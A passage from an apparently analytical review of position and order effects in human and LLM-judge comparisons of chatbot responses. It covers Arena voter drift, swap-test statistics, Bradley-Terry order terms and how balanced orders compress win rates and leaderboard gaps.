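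"Both are bad" votes are particularly useful here because they require an absolute standard. Chen and colleagues assume that each voter has a minimum acceptable quality, $r$. If the voter perceives the qualities of the two responses as $q_A$ and $q_B$, they reject both when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r.$$

Suppose response A is worth 6 and response B is worth 4. A voter whose minimum is 5 chooses A. If the minimum rises to 7, the same voter rejects both, although A is still the better response.

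For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. The share averaged 17.1%. Across the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

People's choices between the responses were steadier. From January to August 2024, the stronger model's share of the decided votes had no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. In the first months of the 2023 data, the stronger model's share fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level, but those months had few votes and only a small set of early models. The share levelled off around the end of 2023, so the evidence that people's relative judgments are stable comes mainly from 2024.

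Harder questions could also make voters reject more responses. When Chen and colleagues allowed for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the prompts, the monthly rise was still 1.57 points. The estimate is more sensitive to changes in the website, ranging from 1.03 to 2.61 points a month depending on how finely the researchers divide the period between changes to the voting page. A rise seems well established, but its exact size is uncertain.

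The votes can't show why people became harsher. Voters may have wanted better responses or become better at spotting faults. The models on the site also improved almost in a straight line over the same months, so the data can't separate the effect of seeing better models from the effect of anything else that grew steadily.

### Months on the calendar or votes already cast

The same pair gets a worse verdict in later months. This could be an order effect, caused by the number of pairs a voter has already judged, or an effect of the calendar date, or both. Chen and colleagues partly separated these by looking only at each voter's first recorded vote. In these votes, "both are bad" became 1.25 points more common with each later month in which voters arrived. People who first voted in August 2024 were 11.6 points more likely to reject a given pair than people who first voted in May 2023. If these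 voters really were new, earlier votes on Arena can't explain the increase.

Some votes logged as first votes probably came from people who had voted before, because the log identifies voters by network address and a regular visitor on a new connection looks like a newcomer. People who share a connection also look like one voter. Still, the steady rise among first votes is hard to attribute to voting experience alone.

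Voters may choose "both are bad" more often as they gain experience on the site, in addition to the rise over calendar time. Within the same month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to be "both are bad". But this comparison is partly between different people, and frequent voters may have been harsher from the start. Comparing each voter's own votes over time is more informative. Among voters followed for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month, or 1.50 after adjusting for the number of earlier votes. On this estimate, about a fifth of the rise is associated with experience. These votes could be weeks apart, so the result doesn't show what happens within one sitting.

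The previous pair a voter saw seems to matter little. Voters did not judge the next pair more harshly after seeing a strong model. For each 100-point increase in the earlier model's rating, the share of "both are bad" votes fell by 0.11 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. When the researchers compared each voter only with themselves, the share fell by 0.25 percentage points, so voters were slightly milder after seeing a strong model.

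This result is weak evidence against a contrast effect like the one that made speed daters pickier after meeting someone attractive. The researchers knew how strong the previous model was in general, but not how good its particular response was. A strong model sometimes writes a poor response, and the previous vote may have been days earlier, so a real contrast effect would be harder to detect.

### Queues of single ratings

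When voters become harsher, both responses in a pair face the same higher standard, so the drift has little effect on a pairwise ranking. It can distort results much more when graders rate responses one at a time. Suppose a company measures how often people reject its own chatbot's responses in January and a rival's in July. With a drift of 1.71 points a month, the rival's chatbot would look about ten points worse even if the two were equally good. The drift on Arena is the opposite of the pattern at Eurovision, where songs tended to gain from appearing late.

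Graders may also go through a warm-up period at the start of a queue, as calibration predicts and the Japanese piano heats suggest. This should barely change the average score in a long queue. Even if the first ten of 200 responses each scored 0.117 standard deviations lower, as the first pianist did, the average would fall by only 0.006 standard deviations. In a batch of ten, the same loss would lower the average by the full 0.117.

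Neighbouring responses can affect a response's score in a queue of any length. If the previous score pulls the next one towards it, as in the face-rating experiment, shuffling the queue spreads this influence evenly across the models. But suppose a grader always sees three models in the repeating order A, B, C, and their responses deserve 8, 6 and 5. With the experiment's pull of 0.21, and no other influence from the previous response, the models would get about 7.7, 6.3 and 5.0. A's lead over B would shrink from 2 points to 1.4, because B always follows the best model and A always follows the worst.

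This example probably overstates the effect because it leaves out the contrast with the previous response, which would partly cancel the pull. Still, keeping models in a fixed order within a queue creates a risk, and shuffling them avoids it with very little extra work.

### How far the contest results carry over

A grader can reread both responses, while a juror can't hear an earlier song again before voting, so the response read last is much less likely to win because it is fresher in memory. But an average code task in Nvidia's 2025 data had more than 3,300 characters of earlier conversation and two responses of about 2,100 characters each, and someone with many such tasks to finish may read each response only once. The comparison is then closer to hearing two songs in a row.

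Finished texts also can't improve by coming later, as live performances might, so the contests may overstate how much order affects the judges themselves.

Contest results can't predict which response in a pair will benefit from its position. The *Bake Off* judges and most people who tasted two identical wines favoured the first item, while song contests mostly favoured later acts. The Nvidia data lean towards Response 2 in the 2024 dataset and towards Response 1 for code in the 2025 dataset, but uneven placement of models could explain either result.

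At the New Wave song contest, the last of sixteen singers beat the first about two times in three. If that advantage grows evenly over the fifteen steps between them, a singer has about a 51% chance of beating the one just before her. In Nvidia's 2024 data, Response 2 won 53.3% of the tasks where graders picked a winner. If position caused that whole lead, its effect was larger between two responses than between two neighbouring singers.

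Part of this difference could come from combining several graders. If three people each have a 52% chance of choosing Response 2 from an evenly matched pair, their majority chooses it 53% of the time. An individual grader's preference may therefore be smaller than the published split suggests. The bias in these human comparisons appears to be a few percentage points at most, but the debate judges' preference for the first speaker suggests that order bias can be much larger in other tasks.

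The contests are a better guide to long queues of single ratings, where graders also have to remember a standard and apply it to one item after another. But the piano heats suggest a brief penalty at the start, while New Wave suggests a longer rise. A grading team therefore can't use a song contest's results to correct its own ratings, but it has good reason to shuffle the queue and check for an order effect.

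## Order effects in language models used as judges

In a swap test, the tester gives a judge the same question and pair of responses twice, reversing the order of the responses the second time. The judge fails if it doesn't pick the same response both times. The test is easier to run on an LLM than on a person, because a model that starts from a fresh prompt has no memory of seeing the pair in the other order.

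LLM judges often change their verdict when the order of two responses is swapped. Published rates of this inconsistency range from 7% of pairs to more than 75%, depending on the judge and the responses. Not all of it is position bias, and some of it has nothing to do with order.

### Telling position bias from noise

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. A judge can therefore fail many swap tests without any position bias, like the human workers in the reversed-pair experiment. If it picks response X over response Y 60% of the time, whichever slot X is in, its two verdicts disagree with probability $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$, or 48%, and these failures favour each slot equally often.

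Now suppose another judge ignores the content and picks the first slot 60% of the time. It picks the first slot in both orders for 36% of pairs and the second slot in both orders for 16%, so its swap inconsistency is 52%, barely higher than the first judge's 48%. The bias is visible in the 20-point gap between the 36% and the 16%.

More generally, let $a$ be the chance that the judge picks X when X comes first, and $b$ the chance that it picks X when X comes second. Across the two orders, the judge picks the first slot both times with probability $a(1-b)$ and the second slot both times with probability $(1-a)b$. The difference is $a-b$, which is how much going first raises X's chance of being picked.

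Averaged over many pairs, this difference can be zero even if order matters a great deal, because a pull towards the first slot in some pairs can cancel a pull towards the second slot in others. Repeated runs in the same order can reveal such hidden effects. Two runs with X first disagree with probability $2a(1-a)$, and two runs with X second disagree with probability $2b(1-b)$. Subtracting the average of these from the swap inconsistency leaves

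$$\big[a(1-b)+(1-a)b\big]-\big[a(1-a)+b(1-b)\big]=(a-b)^2.$$

Subtracting the average disagreement between repeated runs in the same order from swap inconsistency gives a result that can't be negative, so effects in opposite directions no longer cancel. If X wins 80% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, swap inconsistency is 50% and repeated runs disagree 41% of the time on average. The 9-point difference is the square of the 30-point shift (0.3² = 0.09).

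A tester therefore needs both comparisons. The gap between first-slot and second-slot failures measures position bias, and the number of failures beyond those seen in repeated runs shows whether order affects the verdicts at all.

### Fifteen older judges

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Peiyi Wang and colleagues, 2023) and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reported position bias in early LLM judges. The bias remained even though both papers used prompts that told the judge to ignore the order.

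In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test, with 15 judges and more than 100,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, they paired answers from 30 models with answers from a fixed baseline model, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. They also ran a sample of 192 prompts three times each without changing the order.

The table shows six of the judges on MT-Bench, where ties were not an option. The published scores are enough to calculate first-slot failures, second-slot failures and the rate at which repeated runs disagree, although they don't list the two kinds of failure separately.

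| Judge | Repeats in the same order disagree | Swap inconsistency | First slot twice | Second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6% | 18% | 8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | about 0% | 24% | 18% | 6% |
| o1-mini | 20% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8% | 30% | 12% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10% | 30% | 4% | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | about 0% | 33% | 13% | 20% |

GPT-4o and o1-mini changed their verdicts equally often when the order was swapped, but for different reasons. GPT-4o almost always repeated its verdict when the order stayed the same, so nearly all of its reversals come from the change of order. o1-mini's verdicts varied almost as much between identical prompts as between swapped ones, so most of its inconsistency is noise. The sample of repeated prompts is small, and the 4-point difference between o1-mini's two rates could be chance.

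GPT-4 had hardly any overall position bias on MT-Bench. When swapping the two answers changed its verdict, it favoured the first and second positions almost equally often. But order still affected many verdicts, since its verdicts differed three times as often when the answers were swapped as when the same comparison was repeated in the same order.

Shi and colleagues also found that the slot a judge favours can change with the material. On DevBench, a benchmark of software development tasks, GPT-4's reversals favoured the first slot in about 15% of pairs and the second in 2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reversals were balanced on MT-Bench, at about 9% each way, but on DevBench they favoured the second slot in 23% of pairs and the first in 1%. Claude 3 Haiku was the most extreme, with inconsistent verdicts on 77% of DevBench pairs, nearly all in favour of the second slot.

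The task may not be the only reason for these changes, since DevBench also allowed ties and used a different baseline. Even so, a judge that passes a swap test on one kind of material may fail one on another.

### Why close calls flip more often

Shi and colleagues conclude that the difference in quality between two answers strongly affects consistency, while prompt length has very little effect. The conclusion about quality is plausible, but the way they measure quality partly guarantees that result.

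They estimate quality from the judge's own verdicts. A model gets a full win for each pair in which the judge picks it in both orders, and half a win for each pair in which the verdict flips. The quality gap is the distance between the model's resulting win rate and 50%. If there are no ties, this works out as

$$\text{gap} = c\,\left|w-\tfrac12\right|,$$

where $c$ is the share of pairs with consistent verdicts and $w$ is the model's win rate among those pairs. A model that wins three quarters of the consistent verdicts has a gap of 20 points if the judge is consistent 80% of the time, but only 10 points if the judge is consistent 40% of the time. The gap shrinks as consistency falls, even if the answers are no closer in quality.

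Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, provide better evidence because they set the difficulty without using the judges' verdicts. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had each judge compare all 15 pairs in both orders. In the easy version, the answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

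| Judge | Swap inconsistency, easy | Swap inconsistency, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |

All thirteen general-purpose judges in the study did worse on the hard version. When the researchers replaced the Gemini answers with answers from a Qwen model of similar ability, the retested judge's inconsistency hardly changed (38.8% against 38.6%), so the difficulty doesn't seem to come from Gemini's writing style. According to the abstract, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both fail in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the detailed results support that figure only for Gemini. GPT-5 Chat did worse than the much smaller Qwen3 4B.

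These percentages include noise as well as order effects. In a preliminary test on 1,120 pairs, Feng and colleagues found inconsistency of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B, and they describe all of it as positional bias. A judge that can answer "first", "second" or "tie" and ignores order will contradict itself in at most two thirds of pairs, even if it answers at random. Order must therefore have affected Llama's verdicts, provided they were all valid answers, but the other two figures could in principle be entirely noise.

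The researchers also ran two judges ten times and found that the overall inconsistency barely changed. This shows that the benchmark's score is stable, but not that the individual verdicts are. With 9,750 pairs, even the inconsistency of a judge that tossed a coin would vary by only about half a percentage point from run to run.

A simple model explains why close calls are more sensitive to order. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, describe each verdict through its log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that X wins divided by the chance that Y wins. If $\theta$ is the judge's preference for X on content and $\beta$ is its lean towards the first slot, the log-odds are

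$$2\theta+2\beta \;\text{ when X is first,}\qquad 2\theta-2\beta \;\text{ when X is second.}$$

Verdicts in both orders are enough to separate $\theta$ from $\beta$, as with the human preference scores discussed earlier.

Suppose a judge's lean toward the first response adds 0.6 to the log-odds that response X wins when X comes first and subtracts 0.6 when X comes second. If the two responses are equally good, X wins 65% of the time from the first slot and 35% from the second. If X is much better, with log-odds of 3 before any lean, it wins 97% of the time from the first slot and 92% from the second. The same lean therefore changes X's win rate by about 30 percentage points in the close case and by less than 6 in the clear one.

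Zhang and colleagues used their model to detect systematic order effects in verdicts on SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. The model gives each judge its own $\beta$, so the lean can be stronger in some judges than in others, but it assumes that a judge's lean is the same for every pair. For a judge like GPT-4 on MT-Bench, whose reversals went in both directions, $\beta$ would be close to zero even though order often changed the verdict.

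### Tests on judges from 2025 and 2026

*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer judges on the narrow question of where to put an advertisement in a chatbot's answer. Each pair shows the same answer with the same advertisement in two different positions, chosen from the start, early in the text, late in the text and the end. The test was run both with and without a "sponsored" label on the advertisement. Judges answer six questions about each pair, such as which version reads more naturally, which advertisement they would be more likely to click on and which version they prefer overall.

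Across all the questions, the mean swap inconsistency was 31.4%. The most consistent judge, Grok 4.1, averaged 24.4%. Reversals were most common on the question about clicking, occurring in more than 40% of comparisons. The table gives the results for overall preference. The last two columns show how often the judge chose the first version when it didn't declare a tie.

| Judge | Swap inconsistency, labelled | Swap inconsistency, unlabelled | Chose first version, labelled | Chose first version, unlabelled |
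|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 23% | 49% | 49% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 23% | 47% | 48% |
| Grok 4.1 | 18% | 26% | 47% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 27% | 42% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28% | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32% | 43% | 54% | 59% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 33% | 42% | 39% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40% | 45% | 36% | 37% |

Most judges favoured the second version, but Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first. GPT-5.4 had no detectable lean on this question. A rough calculation, which assumes the placements were balanced between the two slots, splits the reversals by direction. With labelled advertisements, about 27 of Gemini's 28 points favoured the second slot, while GPT-5.4's 13 split into about 7 for the second and 6 for the first.

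GPT-5.4's remaining inconsistency could be noise, or order effects that cancel out, as with GPT-4 on MT-Bench. Repeated runs in one order would distinguish between them.

These rates are probably higher than they would be for two unrelated answers, because the versions differ only in where the advertisement appears. The judges also rarely declared ties, and picking a winner between nearly equal answers creates more verdicts that can reverse when the order changes. Their instructions were to choose "Tie" whenever they were uncertain, but on overall preference no judge did so in more than 4.4% of comparisons. Across all the questions, GPT-5.4 declared a tie in fewer than 4% of the cases where the human annotator did.

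The largest directional effect in a recent test comes from video. In *MEDit-Bench*, Ogata, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked a Gemini model to compare a professional editor's cut of some footage with Gemini 3 Pro's cut. (The main text names Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, while the supplement names Gemini 3.5 Flash.) The judge preferred the professional's cut 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. On average across both orders, the judge chose the first video about 68% of the time.

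Noise can't explain the change. A swing of 35.4 points means that the verdict changed in at least 35.4% of the swapped pairs, whereas verdicts from three separate runs in the same order differed in only 13% to 17% of cases. A researcher who tested only one order would have found the judge fairly stable, but the choice of order would have determined which editor seemed better.

The direction is also the opposite of what Gemini 3.1 Pro showed with advertisements. The two studies used different models, material and prompts, so we can't tell which difference caused the reversal. But a company's models evidently don't have one fixed order preference that a tester could look up and correct for.

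Newer models may still be affected by presentation order. The most recent judges in these tests include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, and their results are not direct evidence about models released after them. The rates for 2024 and 2026 judges can't establish a trend either, because the newer judges were given closer comparisons.

### Lists and sequences of scores

A judge can also choose the best of several answers in one prompt. Shi and colleagues tested four judges on lists of three answers, using three orders (1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2) so that each answer appeared once in every position. They counted a judge as consistent only if it chose the same answer all three times.

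This standard is stricter than a swap test because it requires three matching verdicts instead of two. To adjust for the difference, suppose a judge picks its favourite with the same probability every time. The judge's consistency on pairs determines this probability, which gives an expected consistency for lists of three.

| Judge | Consistent on pairs | Expected on lists of three | Observed on lists of three |
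|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 73% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 64% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62% | 42% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70% | 55% | 34% |

The comparison is rough, because the lists contained different combinations of answers and the judge could say that none was clearly best. But for three of the judges, the fall in consistency is no larger, or only slightly larger, than adding a third verdict might produce. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse than expected, and 12% of its attempts gave no usable verdict.

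The list results are less informative about the direction of the bias. Shi and colleagues classify a preference for the first answer as primacy and a preference for either of the other two as recency. A judge that chose at random would pick a later answer twice as often as the first, so it would appear to favour recency. The positive scores of three of the four judges on this measure (0.17, 0.18 and 0.33) therefore don't show that later answers had an advantage.

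The three orders also keep the same neighbours together. Answer 2 follows answer 1 in two of them and never comes directly after answer 3. Each answer appears equally often in each position, but the design can't separate an answer's own appeal from the influence of the answer before it.

A different problem may arise when a judge scores several responses in one conversation. Earlier scores stay in the prompt, so later scores could shift towards them, as happened when people rated a series of faces. Ordinary swap tests don't measure this, because the judge gives only one verdict on a pair before a new conversation starts.

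In *LLMAdBench*, each judge answers six questions in a single reply, with naturalness first and overall preference last. Its earlier answers are part of the text it is continuing, so they could influence the later ones. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the version they had called more natural in 94% to 100% of cases. The figure for human annotators was 97%, so the agreement may arise because the two questions measure almost the same thing.

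Language models allow a cleaner test than is possible with people. In the face-rating study, the previous rating and the previous face had opposite effects, and the researchers had to separate them statistically. With a model, a researcher can keep the earlier and next responses the same and change only the score written between them. If changing that score shifts the next one in the same direction, the score itself has an influence.

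### How the judges compare with people

*LLMAdBench* gives the best comparison of the direction of order effects in people and models, because both judged the same advertisements. About thirty annotators in each version of the test saw two candidates side by side in random order. They chose the left-hand candidate in 50.8% of decided comparisons when the advertisement had a label and 50.9% when it had none. With 1,548 pairs in each version, these small deviations from 50% are well within chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the first candidate in only 35% to 37% of comparisons of overall preference.

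This fits the evidence that people who compare AI responses have a position bias of a few percentage points at most. That doesn't mean people are always steadier than models. The debate judges described earlier strongly favoured the first speaker, and some models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, showed little position bias in the advertising task.

Inconsistency is harder to compare between humans and models. Feng and colleagues had twenty graduate students judge pairs from 50 of their questions, and found inconsistency of 14.5% on the easy version and 33.2% on the hard one. GPT-5 Chat had a similar rate on the easy version (14.3%), as did a large Qwen model on the hard one (33.1%). But the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so that no one would remember an earlier verdict. Two students may disagree about a pair even when they see it in the same order. Without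 a comparison group in which different students saw each pair in the same order, the human figures don't show whether order made any difference.

The video study has a related gap because its human evaluators always saw the professional's cut as Video A. They preferred that cut in 56.7% of their first choices, almost the same as the judge's 55.6% when it saw the cuts in the same order, but a preference for the first video could have raised their figure too. Despite the similar totals, Ogata and colleagues found that human and model verdicts on the same cuts agreed only 59.9% of the time, where chance would give about 50%.

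For both people and models, order seems to matter most in close calls. In Nvidia's 2024 data, most of the second response's lead came from verdicts of "slightly better". But this similarity is weak evidence of a common cause, because in the log-odds model any constant lean has its greatest effect when the responses are nearly equal, whether it comes from memory, reading habits or the way a language model processes text.

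Order effects may have different causes in people and in language models. A person may forget details of the first response, get tired, or read the second less carefully after finding a good answer. A language model given a fresh prompt carries over no fatigue from earlier comparisons, and it has the full text of both responses available when it gives its verdict. If memory were the problem, longer answers should make judges less consistent, but length had almost no bearing on the consistency of the judges that Shi and colleagues tested.

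Most language models process text from left to right, so what they compute for the second response can draw on the first, but not the other way round. This asymmetry resembles one proposed for people, who in theory compare a new item with an old one and give more weight to the new item's features. The resemblance doesn't explain much, because left-to-right processing alone can't determine which position benefits. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick leaned toward opposite positions on the same advertisements.

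A model that seems to favour a position may instead favour a label. *LLMAdBench* labelled the first response "Version A" and the second "Version B" both before and after the swap, so a judge that tends to answer "B" would produce the same result as one that favours the text it reads last. Researchers could separate the two tendencies by sometimes putting Version B first.

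## What position does to win rates and leaderboards

A leaderboard combines thousands of separate verdicts into one score per model, so a judge's preference for one position can bias the scores. The size of the effect depends on how strong the preference is and how evenly each model's answers are split between the two positions.

### From verdicts to scores

A plain win rate is a poor basis for a leaderboard, because a model can raise it by meeting weak opponents. Chatbot Arena and many similar rankings use the Bradley-Terry model instead, which gives each competitor a strength. In the form used by *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), competitor $i$ beats competitor $j$ with probability

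$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i+\alpha_j}.$$

A model with strength 3 therefore beats a model with strength 2 in 60% of comparisons. If $s$ is the logarithm of a model's strength, the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are $s_i-s_j$, or 0.405 in this example. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most likely, taking into account which opponents each model faced.

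Leaderboards usually convert these numbers to the Elo scale from chess. On the common version of the scale, every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so one unit of log-odds equals about 174 points. A model that beats another 60% of the time is 70 points ahead.

In 1977 the statisticians Davidson and Beaver extended the model to cover the order within a pair. The same idea describes home advantage in sport. In log-odds, it has the same form as the earlier model of an LLM judge's lean:

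$$\log\frac{\Pr(i \text{ beats } j)}{\Pr(j \text{ beats } i)}=\begin{cases}s_i-s_j+g & \text{if } i \text{ appears second,}\\ s_i-s_j-g & \text{if } i \text{ appears first.}\end{cases}$$

$g$ is positive when judgments lean towards the second slot and negative when they lean towards the first. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) documents standard software that can fit such a term, and *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends it over average win rates as a minimum for ranking language models.

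### Which data separate position from strength

If model X always appears first and model Y always appears second, the verdicts determine only the sum $s_Y-s_X+g$. Collecting more verdicts in the same order doesn't separate the difference in model strength, $s_Y-s_X$, from the position effect, $g$.

Reversing the order in some of the comparisons solves the problem, as it does for human preference scores. The average of Y's log-odds of winning in the two orders is its lead in strength, and half the difference between them is $g$. But estimating a small lean takes many verdicts. Even when the models are evenly matched, a $g$ of 0.13 needs nearly a thousand to be two standard errors from zero.

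Not every pair has to appear in both orders. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) work out exactly when the data can separate $g$ from the strengths. The comparisons must link all the models and contain at least one loop around which the order effects don't cancel. A pair that appears in both orders is the shortest such loop, but three models that all meet each other also form one, even if each pair appears in only one order.

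For example, suppose A is stronger than B by 0.4, B is stronger than C by 0.4, and the stronger model always appears first. With a $g$ of 0.13, the observed leads are 0.27 for A over B, 0.27 for B over C and 0.67 for A over C. The first two leads add up to 0.54, which is less than the third by 0.13, the value of $g$. Inferring $g$ this way depends on the Bradley-Terry model being right. Anything else that stops the leads from adding up would look like an order effect, so reversed pairs are safer evidence.

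In a common design, every model is compared only with a fixed baseline, so the comparisons form no loops. If the baseline always appears first, position bias gives each model the same bonus, so their leads over the baseline are wrong but their ranking isn't. If the baseline appears first against some models and second against others, and no model is compared with it in both orders, the bias distorts the ranking and can't be detected from the verdicts.

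The effect of position is unusually easy to separate from quality because swapping two responses changes their order but not their content. Swapping doesn't isolate a bias towards length, since a long answer stays long. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that verdicts alone can't separate quality from a judge's bias towards some feature of the content, but makes an exception for position because it can be swapped.

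### A small lean and a large one

In Nvidia's 2024 human preference data, Response 2 won 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%. Uneven placement of the models could explain some or all of that gap, but treating it as pure position bias gives a value for human graders that is unlikely to be far too low:

$$g=\log\frac{41.6}{36.5}\approx 0.13.$$

With this $g$, a model that truly wins 60% of its comparisons wins 63.1% when it appears second and 56.8% when it appears first. If it always appeared second, its score would rise by about 23 Elo points. Two equally good models would end up about 45 points apart if one always appeared second against the rest of the field and the other always appeared first.

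Showing each model equally often in both slots removes nearly all of this effect. The average of 63.1% and 56.8% is 60.0%, so a small position bias then barely affects the win rate.

A judge with a strong lean, at a $g$ of 2, picks the second of two equally good responses 88% of the time. For about 78% of such pairs, it picks whichever response comes second in both orders. Claude 3 Haiku behaved much like this on software tasks. At the same $g$, the model that would win 60% of the time without position bias wins 91.7% of the time from the second slot and 16.9% from the first, which averages to only 54.3% across the two orders.

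| $g$ | Second slot's share, equal responses | 60% model appears second | 60% model appears first | Balanced average | Apparent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70 |
| 0.13 | 53.3% | 63.1% | 56.8% | 60.0% | 70 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 71.2% | 47.6% | 59.4% | 66 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 80.3% | 35.6% | 57.9% | 56 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 91.7% | 16.9% | 54.3% | 30 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% | 6.9% | 51.9% | 13 |

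Balancing the orders therefore removes the bias towards either model, but it also pulls win rates towards 50%. The better model still wins more than half the time, but by a smaller margin than it would if position had no effect.

### Why balanced win rates shrink towards 50%

A slight improvement in one response can easily change the verdict of an undecided judge, but it changes far fewer verdicts when the order of the responses has already made one verdict 88% likely. Averaging over both orders can't restore this lost sensitivity, because the judge was less sensitive in each order.

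Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show that for closely matched responses, the lead in log-odds shrinks by a factor of about

$$1-D^2,$$

where $D$ is the difference between the two slots' shares when the responses are equally good. With a $g$ of 2, the shares are 88% and 12%, so $D$ is 0.76 and the factor is 0.42. This agrees with the table, where a lead of 70 points shrinks to 30.

They tested the formula on 18 LLM judges by measuring each judge's lean on one set of questions and its sensitivity to quality on another. Among the 15 judges with usable results, the predicted and observed shrinkage matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. Some of this agreement is automatic because both figures depend on the same estimated lean, but the match would have been poor if the judges' leans had not carried over to new questions.

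The shrinkage was mild for most of these judges. When Liu and colleagues averaged the verdicts from both orders, the median judge kept 93% of its sensitivity, which would reduce a 70-point lead to about 65 points. Llama 4 Scout kept only 54%. The three judges without usable results probably include some of the worst cases, since one chose the first response more than 99% of the time.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzes an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which language models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. The models saw every pair in both orders, and 27 runs recorded which slot the model chose. In the median run, the model chose the same slot in both orders for 40% of the items, so position decided those verdicts. The share ranged from 8% to 84% across runs.

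An item decided by position adds one win and one loss, so it counts as 50% however good or bad the descriptions are. If a model's texts win 80% of the other items and position decides 40% of all items, the overall win rate falls to 68%. Żatuchin found that leaving out the items decided by position changed a win rate by 14.5 percentage points on average, and by 42.4 points at most. When Llama 3.1 70B judged its own product descriptions, position decided 72% of the items and the descriptions won 63% of all trials, so they must have won about 96% of the items that content decided.

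These differences overstate the compression, for two reasons. Random inconsistency also produces items where the same slot wins twice, so position didn't decide all of them. Leaving those items out also exaggerates the better model's lead, because the remaining pairs tend to have a clear winner. If the two verdicts on a pair are independent in the Bradley-Terry model with an order term, leaving those items out doubles the better model's log-odds, whatever $g$ is. A model with a true win rate of 60% would then appear to win 69%. The true figure for Llama's descriptions may therefore lie between 63% and 96%.

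### When a balanced ranking can still be wrong

Compression narrows the gaps between models without changing their expected ranking if they all face the same opponents equally often, in balanced orders, under one judge with a constant lean toward one position.

The guarantee fails when models face different opponents. Cai and colleagues point out that win rates averaged over both orders generally no longer fit a single Bradley-Terry score per model. This happens because a strong lean shrinks small leads by a larger proportion than big ones. With a $g$ of 2, a lead of 347 points shrinks by about 47%, to 183, while a lead of 694 points shrinks by about 32%, to 475.

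Suppose models B, X and Y are truly 347, 695 and 730 points above model C. X is compared only with C, Y only with B, and B also with C. Each pair is judged equally often in both orders, with unlimited verdicts. X then appears to be 475 points above C. Y appears to be 207 above B, and B appears to be 183 above C, which puts Y only 390 above C. Y is therefore rated 85 points below X, although it is 35 points better. This is an extreme case, and the distortion should be much smaller on a real leaderboard, where each model has many opponents. Fitting $g$ along with the strengths would remove it.

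Data that look balanced can also hide uneven orders. A model might appear first and second equally often overall, but second against its closest rivals and first against weak opponents. Liu and colleagues show that balancing provides its main protection only when order is balanced within each judge and each pair.

In one case, accounting for position changed which model ranked first. A ranking fitted to LLM verdicts on MT-Bench answers put Claude v1 first and GPT-4 second when it ignored position. Adding a position term put GPT-4 first, as did 1,689 human votes on the same answers. The other four models ranked the same either way. First place is usually what people notice on a leaderboard, but one swap between adjacent models is only modest evidence that the adjusted ranking is generally better.

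### How few votes can change the leader

A few votes can decide which model ranks first, even without position bias. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most, and refits the scores to confirm the change. In the first version of the study, which left out ties, removing as little as 0.02% of the evaluations could change the top model.

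In a later version, which counts ties as Chatbot Arena does, Huang and colleagues found that removing even fewer human votes, two of 57,477 (0.003%), made two versions of GPT-4 trade places at the top. With LLM verdicts on Arena data, it took nine of 49,938. The ranking from human votes on MT-Bench was much more robust, and 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) had to be removed to change the top spot.

These are worst cases, since the method deliberately picks the most damaging votes. When the researchers instead removed a random 1% of the human Arena votes, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials, and in 97% of trials when they removed 0.1%. The result mainly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, so there was little reason to call either one the best.

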